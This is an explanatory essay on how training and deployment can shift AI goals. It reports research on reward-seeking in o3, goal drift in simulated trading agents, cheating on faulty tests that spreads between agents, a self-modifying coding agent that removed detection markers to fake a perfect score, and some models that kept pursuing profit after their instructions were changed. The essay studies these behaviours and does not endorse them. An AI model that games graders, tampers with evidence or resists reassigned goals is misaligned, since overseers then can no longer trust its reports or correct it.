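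Training can also amplify traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, the change in one round is:

Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is how strongly selection favours each answer, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) measures how much w and z rise and fall together.

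Suppose 20% of a model's answers are boastful. Boastful answers pass the grader's test 60% of the time and other answers 50%, perhaps because the model tends to boast about the problems it finds easy. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its pass rate, the boastful share rises by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3 percentage points, in one round. After 20 rounds at the same pass rates, about 91% of the answers are boastful, although the grader never checked for boasting. Real training is messier, but Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in the language models they trained.

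Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and a strategy's influence grows by 1% in each update where it helps. If there is only one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task grows about 21,000-fold. If there are ten equally common kinds, the trick helps in only 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold, while a strategy that works on all ten still grows 21,000-fold. The general strategy could start with 1/7,000 of the trick's influence and still overtake it.

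*Physics of RL*, a post that studies a toy mathematical model, similarly concludes that even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, sufficiently diverse training can make it dominant. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Trying to do what the developers meant would too. So the argument gives a reason to expect general strategies, but not reward-seeking in particular.

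This complicates Thorstad's hope that broad training will prevent mistakes like the one made by the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests. Broad training should discourage agents from seeking keys for their own sake, since keys are useless in most tasks. But nearly every task has a grader, so the same training might make high scores a goal in themselves.

### Models that try to please the grader

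A model whose goal is to get high scores is hard to tell from one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. If each copy did what it believed the grader would reward, the model was seeking reward. The researchers conveyed the preferences through training rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise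 it as a test.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
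|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore much more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the invented preferences concerned trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. The model's leanings changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict between two authorities that weren't graders, so the later versions weren't just more influenced by the documents in general.

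The researchers also studied gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in the original model, compared with 86 points in the version trained to cheat.

These results are good evidence that training can change what a model pursues, but it isn't clear whether training changes the model's *final* goals. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to keep its developers from modifying it, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Similarly, the trader from earlier, who learned to value honesty for its own sake, would have been hard to tell from one who had only become better at appearing honest.

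One could try to tell the two apart by convincing a model that a grader will score its work but nobody will ever see or use the score. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would still try to please the grader, while one that wanted only to avoid modification would have no reason to. But the model might not believe it. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such tests and choose whatever they think the testers want.

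The effect may also depend on how developers train a model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it casts little doubt on the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

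Even a model that seeks reward may not do so all the time. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Such a model's priorities would depend on its situation, which would make it less like a paperclip maximiser.

### Agents that lose track of their task

To study how goals change during use, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions, or "system prompt", set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers then used emails from unhappy investors and news of rival funds doing better to push the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal.

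They scored drift by comparing each run with a run without the pressure:

drift = (share of budget invested according to the goal without pressure) − (the same share under pressure)

For example, if an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Negative results count as 0.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. With a simple prompt, the agents' goal drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. A firmer prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

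In another version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while so that it could reduce emissions later, then switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents tended to keep pursuing profit afterwards. This resembles the case of the woman who took an office job to pay for her painting and ended up valuing the job for its own sake.

But the similarity may be superficial. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly matched patterns in the text as it grew longer. If the last 30 entries in a log record purchases of oil shares, a language model may predict that the next entry will too, and buy more. This is closer to continuing a pattern than to revising a goal. The researchers say they are measuring behaviour and make no claims about the agents' inner states.

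Newer models drifted less when Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 rounds of trading under pressure, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted more than slightly. The researchers then gave the newer models a record of 30 rounds in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

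Some of the failures were in carrying out the goal rather than choosing it. After a switch from low emissions to profit, several models put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the environmental shares they already held. GPT-5-mini did much better with a prompt that explicitly required it to use its entire budget, including existing holdings. Like the man who thought being a good friend meant agreeing with people, it may have had the right goal but misunderstood what the goal required.

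Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would give up a goal when instructed to. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers edited the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal instead. GPT and Gemini models switched straight away, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched.

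The models that failed this test were the ones that kept their goal. The models that switched could also count as having kept theirs, because they may have wanted to follow their current instructions all along. Whether an AI has kept its goal can therefore depend on whether "goal" means its task or its reason for doing the task.

Developers have a commercial reason to reduce drift and build agents that stick to a task until someone changes it. An agent that abandoned a customer's accounts to work on something it found more worthwhile would be hard to sell. But the experiments compare only a few models and don't show why the newer ones drift less.

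### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they can influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code specifically to pass it. The instructions forbade cheating.

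When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The next table shows the effect of accepted cheats in a later experiment.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
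|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Not every model did this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why exposure to cheating affects models differently.

The agents' weights were fixed, so training didn't cause the change. Vaid offers two explanations. One is that agents treated acceptance as permission. In support of this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and weren't told this. The other is that the record showed agents how to cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

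Neither explanation requires a new final goal. Suppose a new employee reports her expenses honestly until she sees her manager approve a colleague's inflated claim, and then she inflates her own. She may have wanted extra money all along, and learned only that she could get away with it or how to fill in the form. The change could be entirely in her beliefs.

Vaid also tested whether the change lasted by giving agents a new problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if its first record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed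 the rule on a second problem.

Most of the change therefore seems to have been in the text the agents were reading, and it largely disappeared when they no longer had that text. Honest agents could also counteract the change. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning about the faulty test, and 2 after two warnings.

We normally expect a final goal to last longer than that. But an agent that runs for months and keeps detailed notes might carry its habits from task to task even if its weights never change. The notes would be something like a memory, and the difference between changing the agent's text and changing its mind would be less clear.

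### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to the self-improving minds that critics imagine. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent consists of a language model and surrounding code that gives the model tools and instructions for using them.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent looks at tasks it failed, proposes an improvement to its own code and produces a new version. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

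The agents gave themselves better tools for editing files and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them. They didn't change the language model's weights, the rule for choosing which agents would produce new versions, or the problems that determined their scores, so the standard for improvement stayed the same.

In another test, the researchers asked for a version that would stop pretending to have used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' program used to detect the pretence. This resembles the chess program that gives itself the maximum score without winning, except that the agent tampered with the evidence and left the scoring rule alone. It was a bad way to meet the researchers' standard, and it isn't evidence that the agent had thought about the standard and preferred another.

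Developers could build a system that also rewrites its measure of success. But comparing measures requires a standard, just as comparing goals does, so they would have to fix a standard at a higher level or let the measure change at random, which would rarely help. Developers competing for higher scores also have an obvious reason to control the scoring themselves.

### What developers say they want

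Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these documents differ in how they treat final goals. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, tells models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions. It rules out adopting other goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. A model that followed the document perfectly would change tasks whenever an authorized person told it to, but it wouldn't look for a better purpose.

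The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives reflection a larger role. It describes values that Anthropic hopes Claude will examine and endorse as its own, and says that Anthropic wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection. It also allows for both Claude and people to grow in their ethical understanding.

But Anthropic doesn't invite Claude to replace its own values at will. The constitution asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, and not to influence its own training in ways the people responsible for it wouldn't allow. If Claude decided one of its values was mistaken, it could argue for a change, and Anthropic would decide whether to make it. Such a revision would start with Claude's reflection and take effect through training.

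Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's agreement with the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude is trained on it. What a model says about its goals is limited as evidence for the same reason. If a company trains a model to say that it has thought about honesty and values it, the model's saying so is little evidence that either is true.

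Both documents describe what the companies want rather than what they have achieved. The companies want models that people can still change, so they do not appear to be trying to build either the mind Goertzel hopes for, which would outgrow its original goals by its own judgment, or a paperclip maximiser, which would resist any correction.

### What the experiments can't show

Researchers have to infer a model's final goals from its behaviour, and quite different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training might improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives. Researchers could also mistake worse behaviour for a change in goals. The agents in Vaid's experiments behaved much worse without any clear sign that their final goals had changed.

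None of these experiments measures whether a system revises its final goals after reflection. Højmark and colleagues measure the effects of training, as do Soubki and colleagues, while Arike, Menon and Vaid measure behaviour during use. The behavioural selection model doesn't address such revision either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, says the model's most important omission is the effect of reflection and deliberation on what an AI wants.

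A more direct experiment would give a model time to examine its goals without pressure from users or a grader, and let it propose changes to its own training. The researchers would make those changes, then check whether fresh copies pursued the new goals in unfamiliar tasks, including tasks that reward the old goals more. They would also need to repeat the experiment with models that started with different goals. Even then, a change might come from what the original training taught the model to say about reflection, so they would want to compare models with different training.

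No experiment on existing models could refute the possibility claim, since other designs might keep a goal that every current model gave up. But a single highly intelligent system that clearly had a strange final goal would prove that this combination is possible.
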